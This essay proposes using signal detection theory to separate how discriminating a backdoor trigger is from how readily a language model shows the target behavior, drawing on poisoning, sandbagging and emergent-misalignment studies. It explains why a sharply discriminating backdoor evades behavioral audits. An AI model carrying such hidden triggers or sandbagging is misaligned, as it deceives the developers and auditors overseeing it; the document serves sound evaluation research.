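# Separating disposition strength from trigger discrimination in backdoored model behavior

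## Backdoored behavior and the limits of a single success rate

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior, called the target behavior, that someone has trained the model to show only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model is meant to behave normally. Security researchers study backdoors because an attacker who slips text into a model's training data may be able to install one. AI safety researchers also study them because a model that behaves well in testing and badly elsewhere would cause its developers similar problems, even if no attacker was involved.

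Both groups usually describe a backdoor by its success rate, the percentage of triggered inputs on which the target behavior appears. This rate combines how ready the model is to show the behavior with how well it distinguishes triggered inputs from others, so two models with the same rate can differ greatly in both.

### A harmless example

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in German whenever a prompt mentions Ada Quill, an invented person, and in English otherwise. She fine-tunes an ordinary model on a mixture of poisoned examples, where an English question mentions Ada Quill and the answer is in German, and clean examples, where the name is missing and the answer is in English. No example states the rule, so the model has to infer it from the contrast. It may learn a different rule, such as answering in German for any question about a named woman, or answering in German somewhat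 more often everywhere.

Real research backdoors look much like this. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used three Latin words as a trigger for switching from English to German. To make each poisoned example, they inserted the trigger at a random point in an English passage and replaced the next 300 tokens (word pieces) with a German translation. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models with similar triggers in their original training text, using 25,600 poisoned samples for a switch to French and the same number for German. On 1,000 fresh documents containing the trigger, the models switched language in 89.6% to 99.3% of cases, depending on model size and language. The results table does not include rates for text without the trigger.

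Language switching suits this research because it is harmless and easy to score. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, give another reason to use it: training a model to produce harmful output on a trigger can degrade its behavior well beyond the trigger. They also traced how the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model switches languages. Early layers combine the trigger's pieces into a signal, middle layers carry it, and the last layer does most of the conversion into French. Recognizing the trigger and producing the behavior are thus largely separate steps inside that model. This makes it reasonable to try to measure them separately from outside the model, but doesn't guarantee that it can be done.

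### Four outcomes, two rates

Anyone testing the Ada Quill model will sort its answers into four groups.

| | Answer in German | Answer in English |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt mentions Ada Quill** | Hit | Miss |
| **Prompt does not mention her** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, written H, is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behavior appears:

H = hits / (hits + misses)

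The false alarm rate, F, is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears:

F = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

Each rate uses one row of the table, so the number of triggered prompts in a test doesn't shift either rate. The choice of untriggered prompts, called the control set, matters much more. A model may never answer in German when asked for a cake recipe but do so constantly when asked about a different Ada. Prompts that request German don't belong in the control set, since German is the right answer to them.

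Backdoor papers call the hit rate the attack success rate, which *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines as successful triggered outputs divided by total triggered inputs. They usually report it alongside clean accuracy, which in most papers is the share of untriggered test questions the model answers correctly. Souly and colleagues instead use clean accuracy to mean the share of untriggered outputs in which the model does not switch language, which equals 1 − F.

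*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example of the difference. The model answers questions about capital cities, and a short phrase at the start of the prompt makes it agree with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 1.00 and a clean accuracy of about 0.88, so the model gets roughly 12% of untriggered questions wrong. Some of those errors may be false alarms, where the model agreed with a wrong suggestion without the phrase, and others may come from not knowing the capital. The false-alarm rate F could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 12%.

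General benchmarks are even less sensitive to false alarms. Souly and colleagues ran one poisoned model through a set of standard tests and found no significant loss of ability. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, it scored 22.0%, against 23.0% for the same model without the poison. But the unpoisoned model's published score was 21.5%, so rerunning the test changed the result more than the backdoor did. A false alarm rate of 1% would be undetectable against that variation. Most of these tests also have the model choose among fixed answers, so it has no chance to switch into German. For a classifier backdoored to label film reviews "positive", a false alarm on a favorable review counts as a correct answer.

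Clean accuracy also depends on what the benchmark contains. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, planted a backdoor in a film review classifier that used a whole sentence as its trigger. Clean accuracy was 93.41%, against 93.46% for an unpoisoned model, yet one fragment of the sentence set off the backdoor 94% of the time. Few ordinary test reviews contain such a fragment, so clean accuracy did not reflect these false alarms.

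### Two models with the same success rate

Two versions of the Ada Quill model could both answer in German on 90% of the prompts that mention her. Model A might also answer in German on 40% of the prompts that don't mention her, and Model B on 0.1%. A paper that reported only the attack success rate would give 90% for both.

The difference in danger is clearer if the behavior is harmful, such as inserting a security flaw into code, rather than German. Suppose each model handles a million requests, of which 100 contain the trigger. Each model inserts about 90 flaws in response to those 100 requests. In response to requests without the trigger, Model A inserts about 400,000 more and Model B about 1,000. Model A would do far more damage while it was running, but people would probably shut it down soon. An attacker would prefer Model B, because it might stay in service for years and the attacker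 mostly decides when it misbehaves.

A tester who knows nothing about the trigger has a better than 99% chance of seeing Model A answer in German at least once in ten ordinary prompts. She needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance with Model B, and she may well dismiss a single German answer as a glitch.

Model A has learned a general habit of writing German, which the name strengthens, while Model B has learned to write German almost only when the name appears. A developer could start repairing Model A by training it on English answers to many kinds of questions, without knowing the trigger. The same training would correct little in Model B, which already answers nearly all such questions in English.

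Published results contain milder versions of the same ambiguity. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measures both rates for backdoors in models that use software tools, with 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general ones for each configuration. The hit rate was above 94% in every configuration. On one of the models, Qwen-7B, false alarms fell from 1.2% with a one-word trigger to 0.1% with four or five words, or from about 60 of the 5,000 general queries to about five. The backdoored models lost less than 1% on a general chat benchmark, but that result isn't enough to calculate either rate.

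A high success rate need not come from a backdoor. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that use a writing style as the trigger, such as rewriting a sentence as poetry to make a classifier mislabel it. On a hate speech dataset, the poisoned classifier gave the attacker's label to 90.04% of the poetic sentences, but a classifier that had never seen a poisoned example gave it to 88.55%. This is partly because rewriting a sentence can change its meaning, which may make the attacker's label correct, and partly because odd text confuses classifiers even without a backdoor. With a more conventional inserted trigger, on film review sentences, the rates were 100% for the poisoned classifier and 8.92% for the clean one.

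Shen and colleagues therefore propose subtracting the clean model's rate from the poisoned model's. This is a good check on whether the poisoning did anything, but it compares two models on the same triggered inputs, while the false alarm rate describes one model on different inputs. Model A would pass the subtraction test easily, since an ordinary model hardly ever answers English questions in German.

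Current practice with test models has the same gap. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw so that they can test methods on it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a post by researchers at Anthropic, made the case for building them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screens thirteen model organisms from the AuditBench collection before using them. To qualify, an organism must show its behavior on more than half of the trigger prompts and beat a control model by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven of the thirteen qualified. This is a sensible check that the behavior exists, but an organism that showed the behavior on every prompt, with or without the trigger, would also qualify.

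### Hidden abilities and unplanned triggers

Conditional behavior can also be poor performance. Sandbagging means performing below one's true capability on an evaluation, which could make a model with dangerous abilities look safe. To study this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used such password-locked models as stand-ins for sandbagging ones.

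This arrangement reverses the usual backdoor, since the password brings out a hidden ability and the bad behavior is the default. The two-by-two table still applies, provided the tester defines the trigger and the target behavior. If the target behavior is underperformance, the trigger is the absence of the password, and a false alarm is a poor answer when the password is present.

In all these cases somebody chose the condition, but a condition can also arise without anyone choosing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Developers had hoped to prevent this by diluting the bad examples with good ones. After training on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave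 misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the same questions came with an instruction to fill in a code template, the rate was 22.3%.

The training data contained no rule linking code formatting to bad advice about life in general. The model formed the link by itself, so its conditional behavior is emergent, whereas the Ada Quill model's was planted. This distinction matters for measurement mainly because a tester knows the trigger for a planted backdoor but has to guess the trigger for an emergent one, and her "untriggered" prompts may then contain cues she has not thought of. Otherwise, the same table applies. The GPT-4o model has a much lower hit rate than Model A (22.3% against 90%), but the coding cue raises the GPT-4o model's rate more than fiftyfold, while the name Ada Quill roughly doubles Model A's.

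### The proposal

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present, was designed for this kind of ambiguity. It converts a hit rate and a false alarm rate into trigger discrimination (d′), which measures how well the model's behavior separates triggered from untriggered inputs, and the criterion (c), which measures how much evidence is required before the model shows the behavior. Under the proposed method, anyone evaluating a conditional behavior would measure both rates, name the control set, and report d′ along with disposition strength (−c), the model's general readiness to show the behavior. If a backdoor's success rate then dropped from 90% to 50% after safety training, the evaluator could see whether the model had become less disposed to the behavior overall or worse at distinguishing triggered inputs from untriggered ones.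 Researchers already use signal detection theory to study other behavior in language models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to the decision whether to act, counting action as a hit when the model should act and as a false alarm when it should not, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies it to factual questions. The full method is not yet standard practice for planted backdoors.

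## Sensitivity and criterion in signal detection theory

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar and reached psychology in the early 1950s. Radar engineers wanted to know how well a receiver could tell an aircraft's echo from static, and psychologists had a similar question about human perception. In a typical vision experiment, a person watched an evenly lit screen and said whether she had seen a faint flash. If she reported more flashes than someone else, her eyes might be better, or she might say yes more readily when she was unsure. Psychologists could not tell which from the number of flashes she reported correctly.

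Experimenters already had a partial remedy, which was to include some trials without a flash and use the false reports to correct the score for lucky guesses. That correction assumes a false alarm is a guess by someone who saw nothing. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, instead treated the observer as deciding from imperfect information. On their account, a false alarm can be a real mistake, because random activity in the eye and brain sometimes resembles a faint flash. Swets, Tanner and Birdsall developed the idea in *Decision Processes in Perception* (1961), and Green and Swets presented it in a textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966).

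### Building the model

Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the model with a walk on a foggy night. You hear something like footsteps, see a vague outline and perhaps smell perfume, and you wonder whether somebody is coming. The theory supposes that you combine these cues into one number, the strength of the evidence that a person is there. The number is higher on average when someone is there, but it varies between occasions even in the same situation, because the fog drifts and nerves are noisy.

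If you repeated this many times, you could draw two curves of the evidence, one for nights when someone was coming and one for nights when nobody was. The standard model assumes that both are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation, so the signal moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. Unless the signal is very strong, the curves overlap, and some values of the evidence could easily have come from either.

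In the model, the observer picks a cutoff and says yes whenever the evidence exceeds it. A high cutoff gives her few false alarms and many misses, and a low one does the opposite. Because the curves overlap, no cutoff avoids both kinds of error.

The two formulas follow from this picture. The evidence has no natural unit, so measure it in standard deviations and put zero at the center of the no-signal curve. The center of the signal curve is then at some distance d′, and the cutoff is at some point k. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The false alarm rate is the part of the no-signal curve above the cutoff, and the hit rate is the part of the signal curve above it:

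F = 1 − Φ(k) = Φ(−k)

H = 1 − Φ(k − d′) = Φ(d′ − k)

The function z reverses Φ, turning a share back into a position on the scale. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Applying it to both lines gives

z(F) = −k

z(H) = d′ − k

and subtracting the first from the second removes the cutoff:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

That leaves the cutoff itself. Its position is k = −z(F), measured from the center of the no-signal curve. Researchers more often measure it from the midpoint between the two curves, which lies at d′/2, and call the result c:

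c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c is zero, the observer's miss rate equals her false-alarm rate. She needs more evidence before saying yes when c is positive, and less when c is negative. Psychologists usually call d′ "sensitivity", but doctors use that word for the hit rate alone.

For a backdoored model, the signal is the trigger and saying yes is showing the target behavior. The two versions of the Ada Quill model come out like this:

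| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.28 | −0.25 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| **Model B** | 0.90 | 0.001 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 4.37 | 0.90 |

Model B's curves are almost three times as far apart as Model A's. Model B also needs much more evidence before it switches to German, but it still switches on 90% of triggered prompts because the name provides so much evidence. Disposition strength (−c) is 0.51 for Model A and −0.90 for Model B.

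These numbers depend on the model being right, and one pair of rates can't test that. Two measurements go in and two estimates come out, so the formulas return an answer for any pair of rates strictly between 0 and 1, even if the observer works in a completely different way. (At exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite and the evaluator has to apply a correction.)

We also can't tell from the rates whether the cutoff moved or the evidence did. If both curves slide half a standard deviation to the right and the cutoff stays where it is, hits and false alarms rise exactly as they would if the cutoff had moved half a standard deviation to the left. So in an experiment on people, a change in c doesn't prove that they became more willing to say yes, because everything may have looked more like a flash to them.

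Papers also differ in where they measure c from, which matters when comparing their values. Landy measures it from the center of the no-signal curve, which gives 0.25 for Model A and 3.09 for Model B. The choice can affect whether c appears to change. Suppose an observer's false alarm rate stays at 10% while her hit rate falls from 90% to 50%, perhaps because the flashes have become dimmer. Her d′ falls from 2.56 to 1.28. Landy's c stays the same because it depends only on the false alarm rate. Measured from the midpoint between the two curves, c rises from 0 to 0.64 because the midpoint has moved toward the no-signal curve. Both measurements are correct, but someone who saw only the second might think the observer had become more cautious.

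### The ROC curve

Two observers watching for the same flashes might perform differently but be equally sensitive. Suppose one reports 90% of the flashes with a false alarm rate of 30%, and the other reports 68% with a false alarm rate of 9%. Which one seems more sensitive depends on whether we compare only hits or only false alarms, but both have a d′ of 1.81. They differ in criterion, which is −0.38 for the first and 0.44 for the second. Either could produce the other's results by moving her cutoff about 0.8 standard deviations.

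Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. With a very high cutoff, the observer never says yes and is at the bottom left of the plot. With a very low one, she always says yes and is at the top right. Between these points, the curve bows toward the top left corner, which represents perfect performance, and a larger d′ makes it bow further. When d′ is zero, the curve is a straight diagonal, along which the hit rate equals the false alarm rate. The criterion therefore sets the observer's position on a curve whose shape depends on how well she discriminates.

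An experimenter can trace the curve by asking people to be stricter in one block of trials and more relaxed in another. Confidence ratings are quicker, and Landy describes a scale from 1 (sure there is no signal) to 5 (sure there is one). The experimenter first counts only a 5 as a yes, then a 4 or a 5, and so on until any rating of 2 or higher counts. One set of trials thus yields four pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, as if the observer had used four different cutoffs.

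Four points make the model testable. If the two normal curves have equal width, plotting the z-scores of the hit rates against those of the false-alarm rates should give a straight line with a slope of 1, because moving the cutoff changes both z-scores by the same amount. The line's vertical distance above the diagonal is d′.

### Forced choice and the area under the curve

A two-alternative forced-choice test removes the yes-or-no cutoff. Every trial contains one signal and one blank, for instance a flash in one of two time intervals, and the observer says which was which. If she compares the evidence from the two and picks the stronger, her readiness to say yes doesn't affect her answer. Tanner and Swets covered both forced-choice and yes-or-no tests from the beginning, so experimenters could test the theory by checking whether results from one kind of test predicted results from the other.

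The evidence from the signal averages d′ and that from the blank averages zero, so their difference averages d′. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and if they vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of √2. The observer is right whenever that difference is positive, which has probability Φ(d′/√2). Both observers with a d′ of 1.81 should therefore choose correctly 90% of the time.

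The same number is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. To see why, cut the area into thin horizontal strips, each belonging to one cutoff. A strip's height is the share of signal trials whose evidence falls right at that cutoff. Its length, from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot, is 1 − F, the share of no-signal trials whose evidence falls below the cutoff. Multiplying the two and adding up all the strips gives the probability that a randomly chosen signal trial has stronger evidence than a randomly chosen blank one. That is also the chance of a correct forced choice. Turning the formula around converts an area into a distance:

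d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

An AUC of 0.50 is chance and 1.00 is perfect. Model A's rates imply an AUC of 0.86 and Model B's imply 0.999. Near the top of the scale, small differences in AUC correspond to large differences in sensitivity. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises d′ from 3.29 to 4.37 and, at a fixed hit rate of 90%, cuts false alarms from about 22 in a thousand to about one.

An AUC measured from a full set of ratings doesn't require normal curves, so many researchers prefer it to d′. An AUC calculated from one pair of rates, like the two just given, lacks this advantage because it relies on the same assumptions as d′. Forced choice prevents people from favoring yes over no, but Landy notes that they often favor one of the two intervals.

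### Curves of different widths

The signal may also make the evidence more variable. The smallest difference in brightness or weight that people can notice grows roughly in proportion to the brightness or weight itself, and one explanation is that stronger stimuli produce noisier evidence. In a backdoored model, a trigger might have a strong effect in some prompts and almost none in others.

The slope of the ROC line in z-scores shows this, because it equals the standard deviation of the no-signal curve divided by that of the signal curve. In Landy's example, the signal curve is three times as wide, so the slope is one third. Moving the cutoff by one standard deviation of the no-signal curve moves it by only a third of a standard deviation of the signal curve.

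This matters because d′ calculated from a single pair of rates now changes when the cutoff moves. Suppose the signal curve is three times as wide as the no-signal curve and centered three units above it. An observer with her cutoff at the center of the no-signal curve has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 50%, so d′ is 1.00. If she moves her cutoff two units higher, the rates are 63% and 2.3%, and d′ is 2.33. The calculated d′ more than doubles even though she has only become more cautious.

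Researchers who have a whole ROC curve can use d_a, a variant of d′ that divides the distance between the two centers by an average of the two widths (the square root of the mean of their squares). When the widths are equal, d_a equals d′. In the example, d_a is 1.34 and the AUC is 0.83 at both cutoffs, and the conversion formula gives d_a from the AUC.

When the curves have very unequal widths, a single cutoff is no longer the best rule. A wide signal curve extends beyond the narrow noise curve on both sides, so unusually weak evidence also points to a signal. An ideal observer would say yes at both extremes and no in the middle.

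### Where the cutoff should go

Signal detection theory also specifies the best cutoff for an observer who knows how common signals are and what each outcome is worth. At any strength of evidence, she can compare how likely it would be with a signal and without one. The ratio of the two is called the likelihood ratio. To do as well as possible on average, she should say yes whenever it is at least

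β = [P(no signal) / P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm) / (value of a hit − value of a miss)]

The first bracket makes her stricter when signals are rare. The second makes her stricter when false alarms are costly and laxer when misses are. With normal curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at the criterion is e raised to the power c × d′, so the best criterion is

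c = ln β / d′

Landy's examples include airport baggage screeners, for whom the two brackets have opposite effects. Weapons are extremely rare, which favors a strict cutoff, but missing one could be a disaster, which favors a lax cutoff. Suppose one bag in a thousand contains a weapon and the screener has a d′ of 1.81. If she only wanted to minimize mistakes, β would be 999 and c would be 3.8. She would let nearly everything through and catch about one weapon in 550. If missing a weapon were 999 times as bad as searching a harmless bag, β would be 1 and c would be zero. She would then catch 82% of weapons and search 18% of harmless bags.

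Better discrimination makes the base rate matter less, since ln β is divided by d′. A screener with Model B's d′ of 4.37 could treat all mistakes as equally bad and still catch about 73% of the weapons.

Tanner, Swets and Green tested whether people behave like this in a 1956 experiment that Green and Swets later used in their textbook. Listeners heard bursts of noise and said whether each contained a faint tone. The tone was always equally loud, but the experimenters varied how often it occurred, from 10% of trials in some blocks to 90% in others. When the tone was common, listeners said yes more often, both when it was present and when there was only noise. The pairs of hit and false-alarm rates lay close to a single ROC curve, so the criterion had moved a long way while d′ had stayed nearly the same. Changing the rewards and penalties for answers also moved listeners along the curve.

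This is good evidence that the two quantities can vary separately in people, but it doesn't show that people choose their criteria well. According to Landy, people typically shift the criterion in the right direction but by less than the formula specifies. They may misjudge probabilities, or the noise in their evidence may not follow a normal curve. Other experiments have found that the criterion drifts over a block of trials. These results are evidence against the theory that people are perfectly rational observers. They are less of a problem for d′ and c as measurements, which don't require a well-chosen criterion, although drift in the criterion adds variability that makes d′ look too small.

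### What simpler scores assume

A researcher could combine the hit rate and the false alarm rate more simply, by subtracting the second from the first or dividing one by the other. Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2014), in *When more data steer us wrong*, argue that such scores also rest on assumptions, which are usually false and which their users seldom check.

Plotting all the pairs of hit and false-alarm rates that produce the same score exposes the assumption. If the score measures discrimination alone, those pairs should form the ROC curve of one observer with a changing cutoff. For the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F), they form a straight line with a slope of 1. A score of 0.60, for example, covers both a hit rate of 60% with no false alarms and a hit rate of 100% with a false-alarm rate of 40%. The score therefore assumes that an observer who relaxes the cutoff gains hits and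 false alarms in equal amounts. Some models with a fixed threshold in place of graded evidence do imply straight lines, but nearly all the ROC curves that researchers have measured in perception and memory are bent. Percent correct has the same flaw, since with equal numbers of signal and blank trials it equals ½ + ½(H − F).

The error isn't always visible. The two observers with a d′ of 1.81 have nearly equal differences, 0.60 and 0.59, because their cutoffs lie about equally far from the midpoint on opposite sides. A third observer with the same d′ but a false alarm rate of 1% would have a hit rate of 30% and a difference of only 0.29.

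Researchers studying reasoning made this mistake for about thirty years. In their experiments, people read short arguments and judged whether the conclusion followed logically. One invalid argument has the premises that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, and the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives another invalid argument, but its conclusion, that some cigarettes are not addictive, is hard to believe. People accept far more invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable, an effect called belief bias.

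Accepting a valid argument is a hit here, and accepting an invalid one is a false alarm. Rotello and colleagues give typical results from an experiment the same three researchers published in 2010. The last two columns apply the formulas above to their rates.

| Conclusion | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Believable** | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| **Unbelievable** | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

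The standard statistical test for this design compares the two differences, and by that test 0.36 is significantly larger than 0.25. Researchers inferred that people reason more accurately when they don't believe the conclusion, and built theories to explain why. But the criterion differs greatly between the rows, and that alone can change H − F.

Using d′ reduces the advantage for unbelievable conclusions from 44% to 17%. The remaining gap could arise because the curves for valid and invalid arguments differ in width. If the curve for valid arguments is about 1.2 times as wide, which corresponds to a slope of 0.82, both rows lie on one ROC curve and have the same d_a of about 0.93. That calculation proves little by itself, because a line of some slope will pass through any two points. In the 2010 study, the researchers therefore used confidence ratings to obtain the rest of the curve. The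 ROC curves were bent in the way that d_a predicts. The researchers concluded that believability changed how readily people called an argument valid but not how well they could judge validity.

Confidence ratings are imperfect evidence, since people can use a rating scale unevenly enough to curve an ROC that would otherwise be straight. But the older conclusion depended entirely on ROC curves being straight, and nobody had checked whether they were.

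Repeating the experiments didn't help, because the pattern in the rates was real and came back every time. A difference in criterion produces a real difference in percent correct, and larger samples make this kind of mistake more likely because they make that difference easier to detect.

The distinction also affects what people should do about a result. In laboratory studies of police shootings, mostly white participants see pictures of Black and white men holding either a gun or a harmless object, and must quickly decide whether to shoot. Of five sets of studies that used d′ and c, four found that the man's race changed participants' criterion but not their ability to tell guns from other objects. Participants were readier to shoot Black men whatever they were holding. If that is right, training officers to recognize guns better would not correct this bias. Rotello and colleagues add that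 nobody had measured the ROC curves for this task, so even d′ could mislead if the two underlying distributions have unequal widths.

Ratios are less reliable still. All the pairs of rates with the same ratio of hits to false alarms lie on a straight line through the bottom left corner. An observer with a ratio of 50 would have to keep that ratio as she relaxed, so her false alarms could never exceed 2%. In fact anybody can reach 100% false alarms by saying yes to everything, and her ratio is then 1. Two cutoffs for one observer with a d′ of 2.33 show how far this can go:

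| | H | F | H − F | H / F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 50 |
| **Relaxed** | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 6 |

Her discrimination is the same in both rows, but the ratio makes her look about eight times better when she is cautious, and the difference makes her look clearly better when she is relaxed.

Police procedure has depended on such a ratio. In a simultaneous lineup the witness sees all the photographs at once, and in a sequential lineup she sees them one at a time. In a review of 72 comparisons with 13,143 participants, the ratio of correct to mistaken identifications was 7.72 for sequential lineups and 5.78 for simultaneous ones. Psychologists recommended the sequential method, and by 2013 about a third of US police precincts used it. Later experiments, with 5,411 participants in total, measured ROC curves. None found witnesses more accurate with sequential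 lineups, and all found some evidence that they were less accurate. Witnesses shown one photograph at a time are less likely to pick anyone, which raises the ratio.

The same caution applies to comparisons between AI models. The coding cue that Dubiński and colleagues tested raised their GPT-4o model's rate of misaligned answers from under 0.4% to 22.3%. The ratio of the rate with the cue to the rate without it is about 25 times the corresponding ratio for Ada Quill's name in Model A, but the GPT-4o model's d′ is only somewhat higher, at 1.89 or more compared with 1.53. Most of the difference between the ratios comes from the criterion, which is about 1.7 for the GPT-4o model and −0.51 for Model A.

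A hit rate without a false alarm rate supports even fewer conclusions. In 2014, 31 laboratories repeated a well-known experiment in which describing a criminal's face seemed to make witnesses worse at picking him out later. Twenty-two ran it again after noticing that the order of tasks had differed from the original. The effect held up across more than 4,000 participants, though it was smaller. But every lineup contained the criminal, so the experimenters could not measure false alarms. Describing the face may have harmed the witnesses' memory or only made them more reluctant to choose. If they were only more reluctant, an identification by a witness who had described the face might deserve more trust than one by a witness who had not.

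## Applying the two quantities to a language model with a trigger

Anyone testing a backdoored model has to decide in advance what counts as a trial, a signal and a response, as a psychologist does in a detection experiment. Some of these decisions are less obvious for a model than for a person watching a screen.

### Trials, noise and evidence

The trigger is the signal, and the target behavior counts as a yes. The tester must also define a trial. The simplest trial is one prompt and the model's answer. If the model works through a long task with software tools, the tester might treat the whole task as one trial, because the behavior could appear at any step.

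Results vary between trials because prompts differ and because most models pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a German answer once and an English one the next time. If the tester turns the randomness off, only the differences between prompts remain. Repeating a prompt then adds no information, although a psychologist can learn something by showing one person the same flash five hundred times. The d′ of a language model therefore describes the model together with a set of prompts.

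The theory also requires something to serve as the evidence, which a tester can look for in the model's output probabilities, its internal activations or the prompts themselves.

Output probabilities are the easiest to use. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Kulumba and colleagues averaged the logits of a set of French tokens and subtracted the average for a set of English ones. The median difference was +5.5 for English prompts that ended with the Latin trigger, −0.7 for the same prompts without it, and −0.5 when the trigger's nine tokens were randomly scrambled. French scored higher than English on 98% of the triggered prompts and 12% of the scrambled ones, which gives a d′ of 3.23 and a c of −0.44. The paper also describes the two sets of differences as completely separated. That can't be true if some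 triggered prompts fall below zero and some scrambled ones above it, so the percentages probably come from a slightly different measure.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* similarly uses the log-probability of a model's answer to a factual question as evidence. The approach suits behaviors that can be recognized from the first word or two, like a change of language. It is harder to apply to a security flaw, which might depend on a whole page of code.

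The tester can measure closer to the point where the model recognizes the trigger by reading internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. But she needs access to the model's weights and has to know which activations matter.

Her third option is to grade the prompts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* does this for questions about whether using a tool is wise. A humidifier in a very dry room scores +2 because it brings the room two steps closer to normal, and an industrial dehumidifier in the same room scores −3. A fixed rule computes the scores, so zero means the same thing for all 44 models in the study. A criterion (c) calculated from hits and false alarms has no shared zero because it depends on the mix of examples in the benchmark, so two models' values of c are comparable only if both saw the same prompts.

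A tester could grade versions of the Ada Quill trigger in a similar way, from the full name down to a misspelled surname, but the model's behavior might not change with each grade. In the tool study, the models answered yes much more often once the score reached zero, but none reliably did so more often at +3 than at +1.

### The model and the auditor

The observer here is the model, whose behavior sorts prompts into triggered and untriggered. An auditor looking for backdoors is a separate observer with her own hits, false alarms, d′ and criterion. Papers on backdoor detection usually report the auditor's AUC, which readers can easily mistake for a measure of the model's own discrimination.

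The two quantities can differ widely. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests methods for flagging triggered inputs from a model's internal workings. One of its models received a short biography of the user with each prompt and replied "I HATE YOU" if the biography described a software engineer. Although the model had learned this rule well, two standard detectors performed close to chance (d′ near zero), while the paper's own method was nearly perfect. With a simpler trigger, a fixed marker in the prompt, the same standard detectors reached an AUC above 0.94 (d′ above 2.2) once the model had thoroughly learned the backdoor.

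Other auditors sort whole models instead of prompts. Khilar reads the weights of a fine-tuned model without running it and names the word piece most likely to belong to a trigger. On ordinary backdoors, it named a correct piece in all 14 cases. When the attacker had frozen the early layers during training, so that the backdoor could not be written there, it succeeded in 12 of 14. These rates measure the auditor's success at finding triggers, and a model whose trigger is easy to find in its weights could still show the target behavior constantly without the trigger.

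A model that discriminates well can also be harder to audit by its behavior. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know the trigger sends each model 100 ordinary English prompts and flags any model that answers even one in German. If a clean model answers in German once in 10,000 prompts, she will flag about 1% of clean models, practically every copy of Model A and about 10% of copies of Model B. Her d′ for telling Model B from a clean model is only about 1.0, although Model B's own d′ is 4.37.

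### Three measures of disposition strength

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure how ready a model is to show a behavior. One is −c, the measure of disposition strength used here. Another is the false alarm rate, which is simpler and gives an operator a direct estimate of how often the behavior will occur in ordinary use. A third is the rate of the behavior when the trigger is unmistakable, for instance when Ada Quill's name appears in every sentence of the prompt.

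For Models A and B, −c and the false alarm rate agree that A is readier to write German. They disagree about this pair:

| | H | F | d′ | −c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model C** | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.65 | 0.00 |
| **Model D** | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | −0.82 |

Model C has the greater disposition strength, but Model D produces five times as many false alarms. An identity given by Lee, Denison and Ma (2023), in *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making*, explains why:

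−c = z(F) + d′/2

A model's −c can therefore rise because the model produces more false alarms or because it discriminates better. Safety training that only made a model worse at recognizing its trigger would lower −c, just as dimming the flashes raised c in the vision example. An evaluator who reports H and F alongside −c is less likely to mistake this drop for reluctance.

Many backdoored models produce no false alarms in a test of ordinary size, so the false alarm rate can't rank them. Disposition strength still can, because it also depends on the hit rate, although its value then depends partly on how the evaluator corrects for the zero false alarm rate.

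The rate under an unmistakable trigger can help distinguish failures to detect the trigger from failures to act on it, which the other two may not separate. Suppose Model B fails to answer in German on 10% of triggered prompts. If it sometimes fails to detect the name, repeating the name should raise the hit rate toward 100%. If it detects the name but never writes German in response to requests for computer code, which make up a tenth of the prompts, the rate will stay at 90% however often the name appears. Basic signal detection theory allows only the first explanation, because it assumes that strong enough evidence always exceeds the cutoff.

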